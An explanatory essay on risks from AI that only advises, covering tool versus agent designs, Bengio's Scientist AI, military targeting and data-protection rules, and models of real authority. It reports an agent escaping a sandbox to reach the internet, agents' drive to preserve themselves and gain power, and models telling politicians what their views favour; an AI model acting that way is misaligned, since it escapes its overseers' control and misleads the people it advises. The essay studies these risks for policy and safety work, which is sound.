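# Risks from AI that advises rather than acts

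## What AI advice is and who already takes it

Advisory AI gives a person information, an assessment or a recommendation, and the person decides whether to act on it. Examples include a chatbot that drafts a briefing for a minister and software that ranks suppliers for a purchasing manager. An AI agent, by contrast, sends the email, places the order or changes the code itself. Many rules for AI apply only to systems that act or decide, on the reasoning that a person can always reject advice.

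Governments have long had powerful advisers. Intelligence agencies assess what a foreign state is doing. They do not decide whether to go to war with it, but their assessment can strongly influence the decision. In October 2002, US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgement, in which they wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Congress authorised the use of force against Iraq the same month. An AI system that briefs a head of government would be in a similar position.

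Such cases involve both formal authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. A minister who signs whatever her private secretary puts in front of her keeps her formal authority but has given him much of the real authority. Autonomy is separate from both, and is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving each step. A thermostat has complete autonomy but real authority over very little. If a system writes the only briefing a president reads, it may have a great deal of real authority even though it has no autonomy.

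The usual check on autonomy is a human in the loop, a person who must approve an output before it takes effect. Tony Bader, an executive at the company Innovative Solutions, describes the weakness of this check in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). A recruiter approves a shortlist and a credit officer signs off a loan, but software has already ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. Bader gives no figures on how often this changes an outcome.

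### One decision in six steps

Take a government that must decide whether to bomb a site where it suspects a hostile state of building weapons.

| Step | What happens | What an adviser can shape |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellites, intercepts and informants supply raw material | Where to look next, and which items reach an analyst |
| Assessment | Analysts judge what the site is and how sure they are | The judgement and the confidence attached to it |
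| Options | Planners list what the government could do | Which choices appear on the list |
| Recommendation | Someone proposes one option | The proposal and the reasons for it |
| Approval | The president says yes or no | Only what the president knows by then |
| Execution | Aircraft strike the site | Nothing, unless the system also acts |

An adviser with no access to the aircraft can directly shape four of the six steps and also influence the approval. Suppose analysts who rely on the system report with high confidence that the building holds warheads, and planners who rely on it offer a strike tonight or a riskier one next month. If the president then says yes, she is using her formal authority on a question that others have largely answered. Keeping a human in the loop places a person at the approval step but does not by itself address the adviser's influence on the earlier steps.

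Engineers use the term "decision-support system" for software that gathers data and offers a decision maker assessments, rankings or options. Armed forces already use such systems to help choose targets.

### Why advice came to look like the safe mode

Researchers who worried about very capable AI were among the first to propose limiting it to advice. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined what they called an Oracle AI, which does nothing except answer questions. They asked whether this restriction would let people control a superintelligent system with flawed goals. They thought an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

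In May of that year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a bolder claim in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He criticised a research group on AI risk for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. Both a tool and an agent begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can replace the instruction to execute the action with an instruction to display it.

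Karnofsky distinguished a tool AI from an oracle, which he understood as an agent trapped in a box, with goals that its keepers had to hold in check. A tool in his sense has no goal that deception would serve, so he saw no reason to expect trickery, though it might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first. He concluded that a general AI in tool mode would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same AI in agent mode, and that people should expect AI to take the form of a tool by default, since nearly all software already did.

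Critics objected to the step where the program chooses what to display. A chess program that recommends a pawn move has searched millions of positions, far more than anyone can read, so it needs a rule for picking what to show. That rule has to refer to the user. It could be to show whatever leaves the user with the most accurate beliefs, the most satisfied, or the best off. A program that follows any of these rules chooses its words by their effect on the user, which the tool was supposed to avoid.

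A reader raised another difficulty in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum thread that reprinted this part of the essay. The reader asked whether the program predicts what happens if people carry out action A or what happens if the program outputs A. The two predictions may be nearly the same for a driving route, but they differ for a forecast that a bank will fail, because depositors who read the forecast may cause the failure.

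The essayist Gwern Branwen accepted that tool AIs might be safer than agents but doubted that they would last. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will beat tools commercially, because people want results rather than advice, and technically, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns better. On the commercial side, if human approval takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. Branwen also describes the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. Grandmasters at first chose the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 the humans' own mistakes increasingly decided games.

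The right to refuse advice is useful only while the person can tell good advice from bad, and that gets harder as the adviser gets better. Chess players could learn when to defer because a game gives a clear result within hours. But a president who orders a strike on a building may wait years to learn what was inside, and may never find out if the strike is called off.

The most developed recent proposal for an AI that only advises is the "Scientist AI" of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the world that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions like the bank forecast, the paper proposes that users could ask for a prediction about an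 imagined world where the Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence. But such a forecast describes a world in which nobody acted on it, and a government usually wants to know what will happen if people do.

In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its researchers divide agency into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero says the plan is to restrict the first two and pursue only intelligence.

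In July 2026 the group published a mathematical safety case. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a predictor that estimates the probability of a statement y in a context x, as close as it can get to what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the same data and starting assumptions. The design rests on two requirements:

- The training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X", so that the predictor treats human statements as evidence to explain and does not learn to imitate the speakers.
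- The training never rewards the predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. The paper calls this consequence invariance.

A separate guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it is predicted to raise the risk of harm, compared with staying silent, by more than a set threshold. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few of the possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training pushes towards them.

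The safety proof addresses hidden goals inside the predictor, but not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Its standard for safety is what the data support, which may differ from the truth, so a disinterested predictor with poor evidence could still assign a high probability to weapons being in an empty building. The step that sorts claims from facts has a list of requirements so far, but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions yet to be tested by experiments. In late November 2026, the group still described acting as a guardrail for other systems as an expected use of the Scientist AI. A forum essay, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, is more pessimistic and predicts that a successful version would run into the same alignment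 failures as agentic AI.

### The case that action is the greater danger

All these proposals rest on a view shared by many people in the field, that the gravest risks come from AI that acts. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power, and that nobody yet knows how to specify goals that avoid this. Management teachers make a more everyday version of the point. London Business School's *Who's in charge?* contrasts "advice risk" with "execution risk". People keep the final say when AI only makes suggestions, but when it executes, errors can multiply before anyone notices and may be hard to undo. Ekaterina Abramova, who teaches there, cites an agent that got out of a closed test environment without internet access, reached the internet and documented how it had done so.

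It is hard to dispute that any single model is less dangerous as an adviser than as an agent. An agent can do everything an adviser can, including mislead the people who oversee it, and it can also act on its own. Bad advice also takes effect only as fast as people act on it, which leaves time for a colleague to object.

But people give agents and advisers different decisions. Governments readily let officials ask an AI for ideas about a pension law, but are slow to let it rewrite the law by itself. So advice can reach higher-stakes questions than action does, and the only reassurance is that a human can refuse it. Abramova herself says that approving large volumes of automated decisions at speed does not count as control. The person needs time, information and the authority to stop the system. Whether a minister reading an AI-drafted summary late at night has all three will vary from office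 to office.

### Who takes AI advice now

In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (2026), the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch used public registers, freedom-of-information requests and small experiments to try to find out how governments use chatbots in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said in a speech that he tried an AI tool on his government's "active pension" bill and was astonished by its suggestions, which went as far as specific wording. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. He dictates loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three additions, reflects, and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots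 in his capacity as minister.

In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. The seven prompts were mostly simple questions, such as which podcasts to appear on and why small firms were slow to adopt AI. The government later rejected broader requests of this kind as "vexatious". Redbox, a chatbot the government built for its own officials, had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT. The Swiss federal administration has its own tool, GovGPT, which has been covered in the press but not on official websites.

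Some governments have given AI systems official titles. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026 and also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Albania has given its "AI minister", Diella, the job of handling public procurement, which is closer to acting than to advising.

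Intelligence agencies also use AI. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 US agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available data and answers follow-up questions. In the strike example, analysts would use such a system at the collection and assessment steps.

None of this proves that a chatbot has decided a policy. The most striking possible case is the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind the tariff rates and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, with warnings that it was simplistic. AlgorithmWatch calls the link "admittedly unprovable", and officials could have come up with such a simple formula without a chatbot.

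In one of the group's experiments, a model answered two emails about AI regulation. One came from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician who favoured strong rules, and the other from the office of Merz, who worried about the burden on firms. Both asked for an evidence-based view that acknowledged uncertainty. The model told Esken's office that the evidence better supported strong regulation, and told Merz's office that it better supported caution against sweeping regulation, both with medium confidence. The emails differed in the views they expressed as well as in the names, so the test cannot show which of these changed the answer. Either would matter to an official who had written "I am briefing Minister X" at the top of a prompt, as some government guidance recommends.

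In another test, the researchers asked for a rating of one argument for nuclear power and changed only its source. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to an economic institute at ETH Zurich and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Many human readers would instead give extra credit to a group that argues against its own position. AlgorithmWatch's tests were small, and in other cases such changes made no difference, so the tests show that the effect can occur but not how often.

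An official who checks the facts in either reply to the politicians might find nothing wrong, because the slant is in how the reply weighs those facts. Official guidance barely addresses this problem. The British government's AI Playbook calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to review outputs, while the German federal guidelines ask for human oversight and let each authority decide which steps can use AI. As AlgorithmWatch points out, an official who skims a text and approves it has technically met a requirement to keep a human in the loop.

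## Rules that begin where a machine acts alone

Most regulation assumes that the people who carry out an activity control it and can therefore answer for it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain that a system breaks this link between control and responsibility when it makes decisions and carries them out by itself. They think the link holds when a system only analyses and presents information. A bank that follows bad advice from software is as responsible for the result as it would be for any other bad decision. Its staff may start to rubber-stamp the software's suggestions, but Reed and colleagues leave it to the bank to prevent this through training and procedures.

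Lawmakers have therefore aimed many of their new rules at systems that act or decide alone. Some rules apply when a system acts, for example by firing a weapon, and some when it makes a decision without real human involvement. Others apply when its output weighs heavily in a person's decision. Critics say that rules based on autonomy fail to cover advice. They are largely right about weapons. Their criticism applies less to European data protection law, because of a 2023 court ruling, and less still to rules based on how much weight an output carries. But hardly any of the rules cover advice to a government about war or general policy.

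### Weapons that select and engage targets

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires senior review for most weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, does not need this review. It must still pass realistic tests, have controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

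The directive covers some advisory software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify possible targets and point them out to the operator. If a missile launcher's own software highlights a tank on the gunner's screen, the directive's rules on testing and controls apply to that software. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so a program on an intelligence analyst's computer that identifies the same tank can fall outside it.

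This gap is the main complaint of *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In the memo's example, analysts ask a system to find and rank targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the system matches available aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the system offers a new plan that relies only on forces already in the area and uses a bomb with a larger blast radius, and it updates the estimate of civilian harm. A commander and a legal officer weigh the added risk against the chance that the target escapes.

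People make choices at several points in this process, which need not involve an autonomous weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in their memo that such tools have escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly assume that human judgement stays intact when a tool shapes a decision rather than executing it. They list several ways the tools could go wrong. An enemy could feed the system false sensor data. The system could learn a slightly wrong goal, such as preferring targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. It could also understate civilian harm because its users would like a low number. Researchers have observed these types of failure in experiments with frontier models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim only that they could plausibly occur in military operations too. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support.

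*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also calls for a wider directive. It argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, even though the software that directs many drones at once increasingly makes the decision to strike. The paper would redefine an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive would then cover command software that orders strikes by itself, but it would still leave out the ranked list in the IAPS example, because a commander approves the strike.

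The Pentagon may already have changed where its 2023 directive begins to apply. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the deadline fell in early September. The memorandum covers more than the 2023 directive does, because it requires national security agencies to make sure that all the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, including AI that only advises. It also orders a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems.

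The same memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers. NSPM-11 has no equivalent rule in its public text, although the policies and classified annex it orders could restore one.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, which could help investigators reconstruct a bad recommendation. It would also prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". But it would not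 ban AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to do, so an AI system could still recommend what a nuclear missile should hit. The guardrails were not yet law in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include them in the final bill.

### The UN talks and the difference between a weapon and an adviser

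Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that they have no agreed definition. The working text of the talks describes a system that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. Like the US directive, this text does not cover software that only selects targets, because the system must also engage them.

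*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines whether these talks should also cover decision support. It divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only during the mission, while decision-support systems work across several phases. Because a decision to use force can begin well before the mission does, a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave out much of the process that leads to a strike.

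Blanchard and Bruun also find that the two technologies cause harm in different ways. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, it can attack at once. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the harm depends on someone acting on it. Lawyers therefore ask whether a weapon's users can foresee and control what it does, while for a decision-support system they ask how far a commander may rely on it when judging whether an attack is lawful. The law of armed conflict binds the commander either way, so it covers the military use of AI advice even where no rule mentions it.

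In their study, Blanchard and Bruun set out three options: add decision support to the existing talks, start a new process for it, or take no specific approach. They think the evidence could justify any of the three and that the choice depends on political will, but they recommend that states consider a dedicated process. Some broader efforts already cover advice. The non-binding Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, counts decision support as a military use of AI. Under the declaration, states should train personnel to resist automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

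In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object that people on both sides of this debate apply criticisms of one military system to another. For a missile that makes its final choice of target within limits set by its operators, the main concerns are whether it is reliable and predictable, and how often it will hit the wrong thing. A system that recommends targets raises further concerns about how its presentation of options steers people, and whether they hand over a decision about who may live or die. Wood and colleagues think that autonomous weapons raise this last concern less. Even two intelligence tools can have very different problems. Facial recognition may work worse for some ethnic groups, while software that summarises intercepted Russian speech may misread a harmless local expression as suspicious.

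This is a good reason not to simply add the words "decision support" to a directive on weapons. For example, Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for switching functions off, which help with a runaway weapon but do little about a misleading estimate of civilian casualties. The objection also applies to treating advice as the safe option, since removing a machine's power to fire does not solve the problems of framing and offloading.

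### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Whether a nuclear pledge covers advice depends on small differences in wording. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to advisory systems, such as one that assesses whether enemy missiles are on their way.

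In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would not violate that statement, since a human would have made the decision.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That requirement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but a person can meet it by approving a machine's recommendation. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

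### Decisions based "solely" on automation

In civil law, the trigger is more often a decision than an action. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

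Read literally, the word "solely" excludes every case in which a person makes the final decision on a machine's advice. Before the law took effect in 2018, European data protection authorities adopted guidelines that rule out the crudest way to exploit this, which is to add a token human gesture. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uses of AI probably still escape these rules, and that companies have an incentive to mention a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. It overstates one consequence when it says that the right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. People can ask for their personal data however an organisation made its decision, but the GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic involved only for automated decisions.

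The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to sue over damage from AI. In the preamble, the drafters saw no need to cover cases where a system only gave information or advice and a human then acted on it, because they thought a victim could trace such damage to the human as easily as if no AI had been involved. That may be true when the AI's role is small, but it is less convincing when the human had no practical way to check the advice, because the victim may then be unable to show that the human was at fault.

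#### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "solely" much more broadly. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

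The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the lender to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's decision counted, the woman could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, because it was not the decision maker, or from the lender, because it would not know how the score worked.

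This ruling is the clearest legal recognition that someone can have formal authority without real authority. The lender had the right to decide, but the court looked at what settled the matter in practice. The ruling weakens the claim that the GDPR ignores advice, but it covers only decisions about individuals that rest on their personal data, and someone has to show how strongly the decision maker relied on the output. That was easy to show for a score that nearly always settled the outcome, but it would be much harder for a ten-page briefing that a minister read alongside three others.

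#### What human oversight has to mean

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined why a human reviewer often changes less than people expect. Among the mistaken assumptions in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) are these:

- The system will only meet conditions that its designers planned for.
- It will hand over to a person when a case is unusual.
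- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a human supervises it.
- The human operator has the authority to overrule the system.
- People and machines work better together.

The EDPS's example of a supervised decision is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS's example of missing authority is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to set grades in 2020. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

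The EDPS concludes that where people rely heavily on recommendations, organisations should presume "automation by default" and treat the system as if it ran on its own. This would extend the reasoning in the SCHUFA case to many more advisory systems. But the EDPS presents it as practical guidance and says it is not interpreting the law.

Britain's rules still focus on automated decisions, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the test for them. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

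California has two rules that treat the same software differently. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the requirements on automated decisions. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped that language.

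By contrast, the state civil rights regulator's employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making" about a job or a benefit of employment. If a recruiter carefully reviews a software ranking of applicants, the employment rules apply but the privacy rules on automated decisions do not.

### How much the output weighs

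The EU's AI Act counts both recommendations and decisions as outputs of an AI system. It puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk", many of which only advise. The high-risk list covers systems that evaluate job applicants, score people for credit, assess evidence for the police, or help judges research facts and law. A judge who uses such a system still writes the judgment, but the developer must meet requirements on data quality, testing and documentation.

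Article 6(3) contains an exemption for systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". At least one of four conditions must hold. The system

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review; or
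- performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies.

The phrase "materially influencing" addresses the real authority a system has over a decision. But the exemption for preparatory tasks could still cover systems with considerable influence. Summarising an asylum seeker's file for an official is preparatory work in one sense, yet the official may never learn of a fact the summary left out. The provider makes the first judgement about whether its own product qualifies for the exemption and must document its reasoning.

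Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, especially when a system provides "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". The EU's legislators therefore foresaw that people might follow advice too readily, but a duty to make overseers aware of the bias does not guarantee that they will resist it.

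These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses described above. Article 5, a separate provision that has applied since February 2025, can apply to a chatbot that only talks. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

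The Act has two large gaps for high-stakes advice to governments. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether those systems act or advise. Its high-risk list also covers only particular uses, mostly ones that affect identifiable people, and does not include advising a cabinet on energy policy.

#### The "principal basis" test in Washington

US federal agencies apply a test that can cover AI that only advises a human decision-maker. Under M-25-21, guidance that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide for human oversight. If a benefits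 officer signs whatever the software recommends, the software is a principal basis for the decision.

The rule's weak point is the word "principal". An agency could say that its official considered five factors and that the AI supplied one. That could be true even if the AI also chose which documents the official saw for the other four.

M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems. But under NSPM-11, the officials writing a policy for those systems should make it as consistent as appropriate with civilian guidance, explicitly including M-25-21. If they carry over the "principal basis" test, it could cover intelligence assessments and target recommendations. That would do more to close the gap in military rules than widening the definition of an autonomous weapon.

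#### Medical advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that gives recommendations to doctors from the legal definition of a medical device, so it does not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must work from medical information such as a patient's records, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the doctor independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

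This exemption is based on the reasonable assumption that advice is safer when its user can check it. The FDA applied this strictly in its 2022 guidance. It did not exempt software for urgent decisions, because a doctor who has minutes to act cannot review the reasoning, or software that gives a single specific answer instead of a set of options. In January 2026 the agency relaxed the rule on single answers for cases where only one option is medically appropriate.

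The medical rule depends on the conditions under which a person receives advice, while most weapons rules do not. A targeting officer with two minutes to approve a strike is in much the same position as a doctor in an emergency. The law regulates the doctor's software as a device, but the officer's software falls outside the 2023 weapons directive. The medical exemption, however, requires only that the doctor be able to review the basis for the advice, without proof that she does.

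### What AI developers test for

The companies that build the most capable models publish their own rules, called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework covers which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Common categories are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Several companies also look for signs that a model could evade human control.

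These frameworks do address advice. In the standard biological threat, a chatbot explains to someone with little training how to make a pathogen. The model only answers questions, and a human carries out every step. Developers test for this because they expect the person to be malicious and the advice to be good. They pay much less attention to a well-meaning official who receives bad advice.

The risk category closest to harmful advice is persuasion, or manipulation. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, listed it as one of four tracked risks, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it did not meet new criteria that a tracked harm be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour,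 limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also stopped tracking autonomy as a category, but kept parts of it in the framework as research subjects and began to track AI self-improvement.

One argument for the change is that a company can test whether a model knows how to culture a virus far more easily than whether it could mislead a cabinet, and a test with no clear threshold gives little protection. But persuasion can meet the last criterion, because a government cannot reverse an air strike it was misled into ordering, even though it could correct a poor pension forecast the next year.

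Anthropic also left persuasion out of its 2024 policy, saying that researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model crosses the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as the likely result. The company classed this as a misuse risk, so the threshold mainly concerns people who deliberately use a model to manipulate others. It does not cover a model that accidentally misleads its own user.

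The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines to include the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". OpenAI signed the code, so it has committed to assessing in Europe a risk it removed from its own framework three months earlier. Anthropic and Google also signed, while Meta refused.

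### A loan, a strike and a pension bill

| Trigger | Rules | Advice they reach | Advice they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text); UN talks on autonomous weapons; Senate draft on nuclear launch | Under the directive, targets that a weapon's own software points out | Target lists and strike plans from separate software |
| The system decides alone | GDPR Article 22; UK data law; California's privacy rules | Scores on which a decision maker draws strongly (GDPR); recommendations without meaningful human review | Recommendations that a person really does weigh; general policy |
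| The output carries weight | AI Act high-risk rules; M-25-21; California's employment rules; US medical software rules | Much advice about hiring, credit, benefits and health | Military and national security uses; most advice on general policy |
| The model has a dangerous capability | Developers' frameworks; EU Code of Practice | Help with weapons; in some cases, manipulation | Honest mistakes and unintended slant |

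The criticism that the law overlooks AI systems that only advise is out of date for credit scoring in Germany. A loan applicant there is fairly well protected if a scoring system gives her bank bad advice. She can use the SCHUFA ruling to seek an explanation of her score, and the AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk.

The charge mostly holds for a strike on a suspected weapons site. If the United States uses an autonomous weapon for the attack, the directive requires tests and usually senior approval for that weapon. The 2023 text requires neither for the software that identified the building. The software must meet NSPM-11's general requirement for reliable AI, and the commander must obey the law of armed conflict, but no public rule specifies how much an officer may rely on the software or what she must check.

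The pension bill on which Chancellor Merz tried an AI tool has even less protection. The bill is not a decision about an individual, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and drafting legislation is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The ban on manipulative techniques would apply only if the tool distorted his choices in a way likely to cause significant harm. The developer may have to assess whether its model could manipulate high-stakes decision-makers. A model that only leans towards what the chancellor already believes might pass that assessment, and nothing else in these rules requires anyone to check for that bias.

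## How an adviser without authority can decide the outcome

A law that reserves the final decision for a person protects that person's formal authority. Economists have modeled how much real authority can still pass to an adviser. In their models, the leader is rational, knows what the adviser wants and is free to ignore him. She often follows his advice anyway, because on average she does at least as well as she would by deciding alone.

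### An adviser who knows more

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a leader and a subordinate who advises her, choosing among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. At least one project would be a disaster, so someone who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random. The leader learns every project's value with probability E, and the adviser does with probability e. If the leader learns the values, she picks her favourite. If only the adviser does, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, so he decides the outcome in (1 − E) × e of cases.

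Suppose a head of government works out the answer herself 10% of the time and her adviser does so 90% of the time. The adviser then has real authority in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), and she has it in 10%. In the other 9%, neither of them knows enough and nothing happens.

This works only if their interests are close enough for her to gain by following him. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a congruence parameter, α, the share of her best possible gain that she can expect from his favourite project. If α is 0.6, she gets about 59% of the best possible gain on average (0.1 + 0.81 × 0.6), not counting the effort of investigating, compared with 10% without him. So an adviser with real authority can be very good for the leader, even though he sometimes talks her into a project she would have rejected had she known more.

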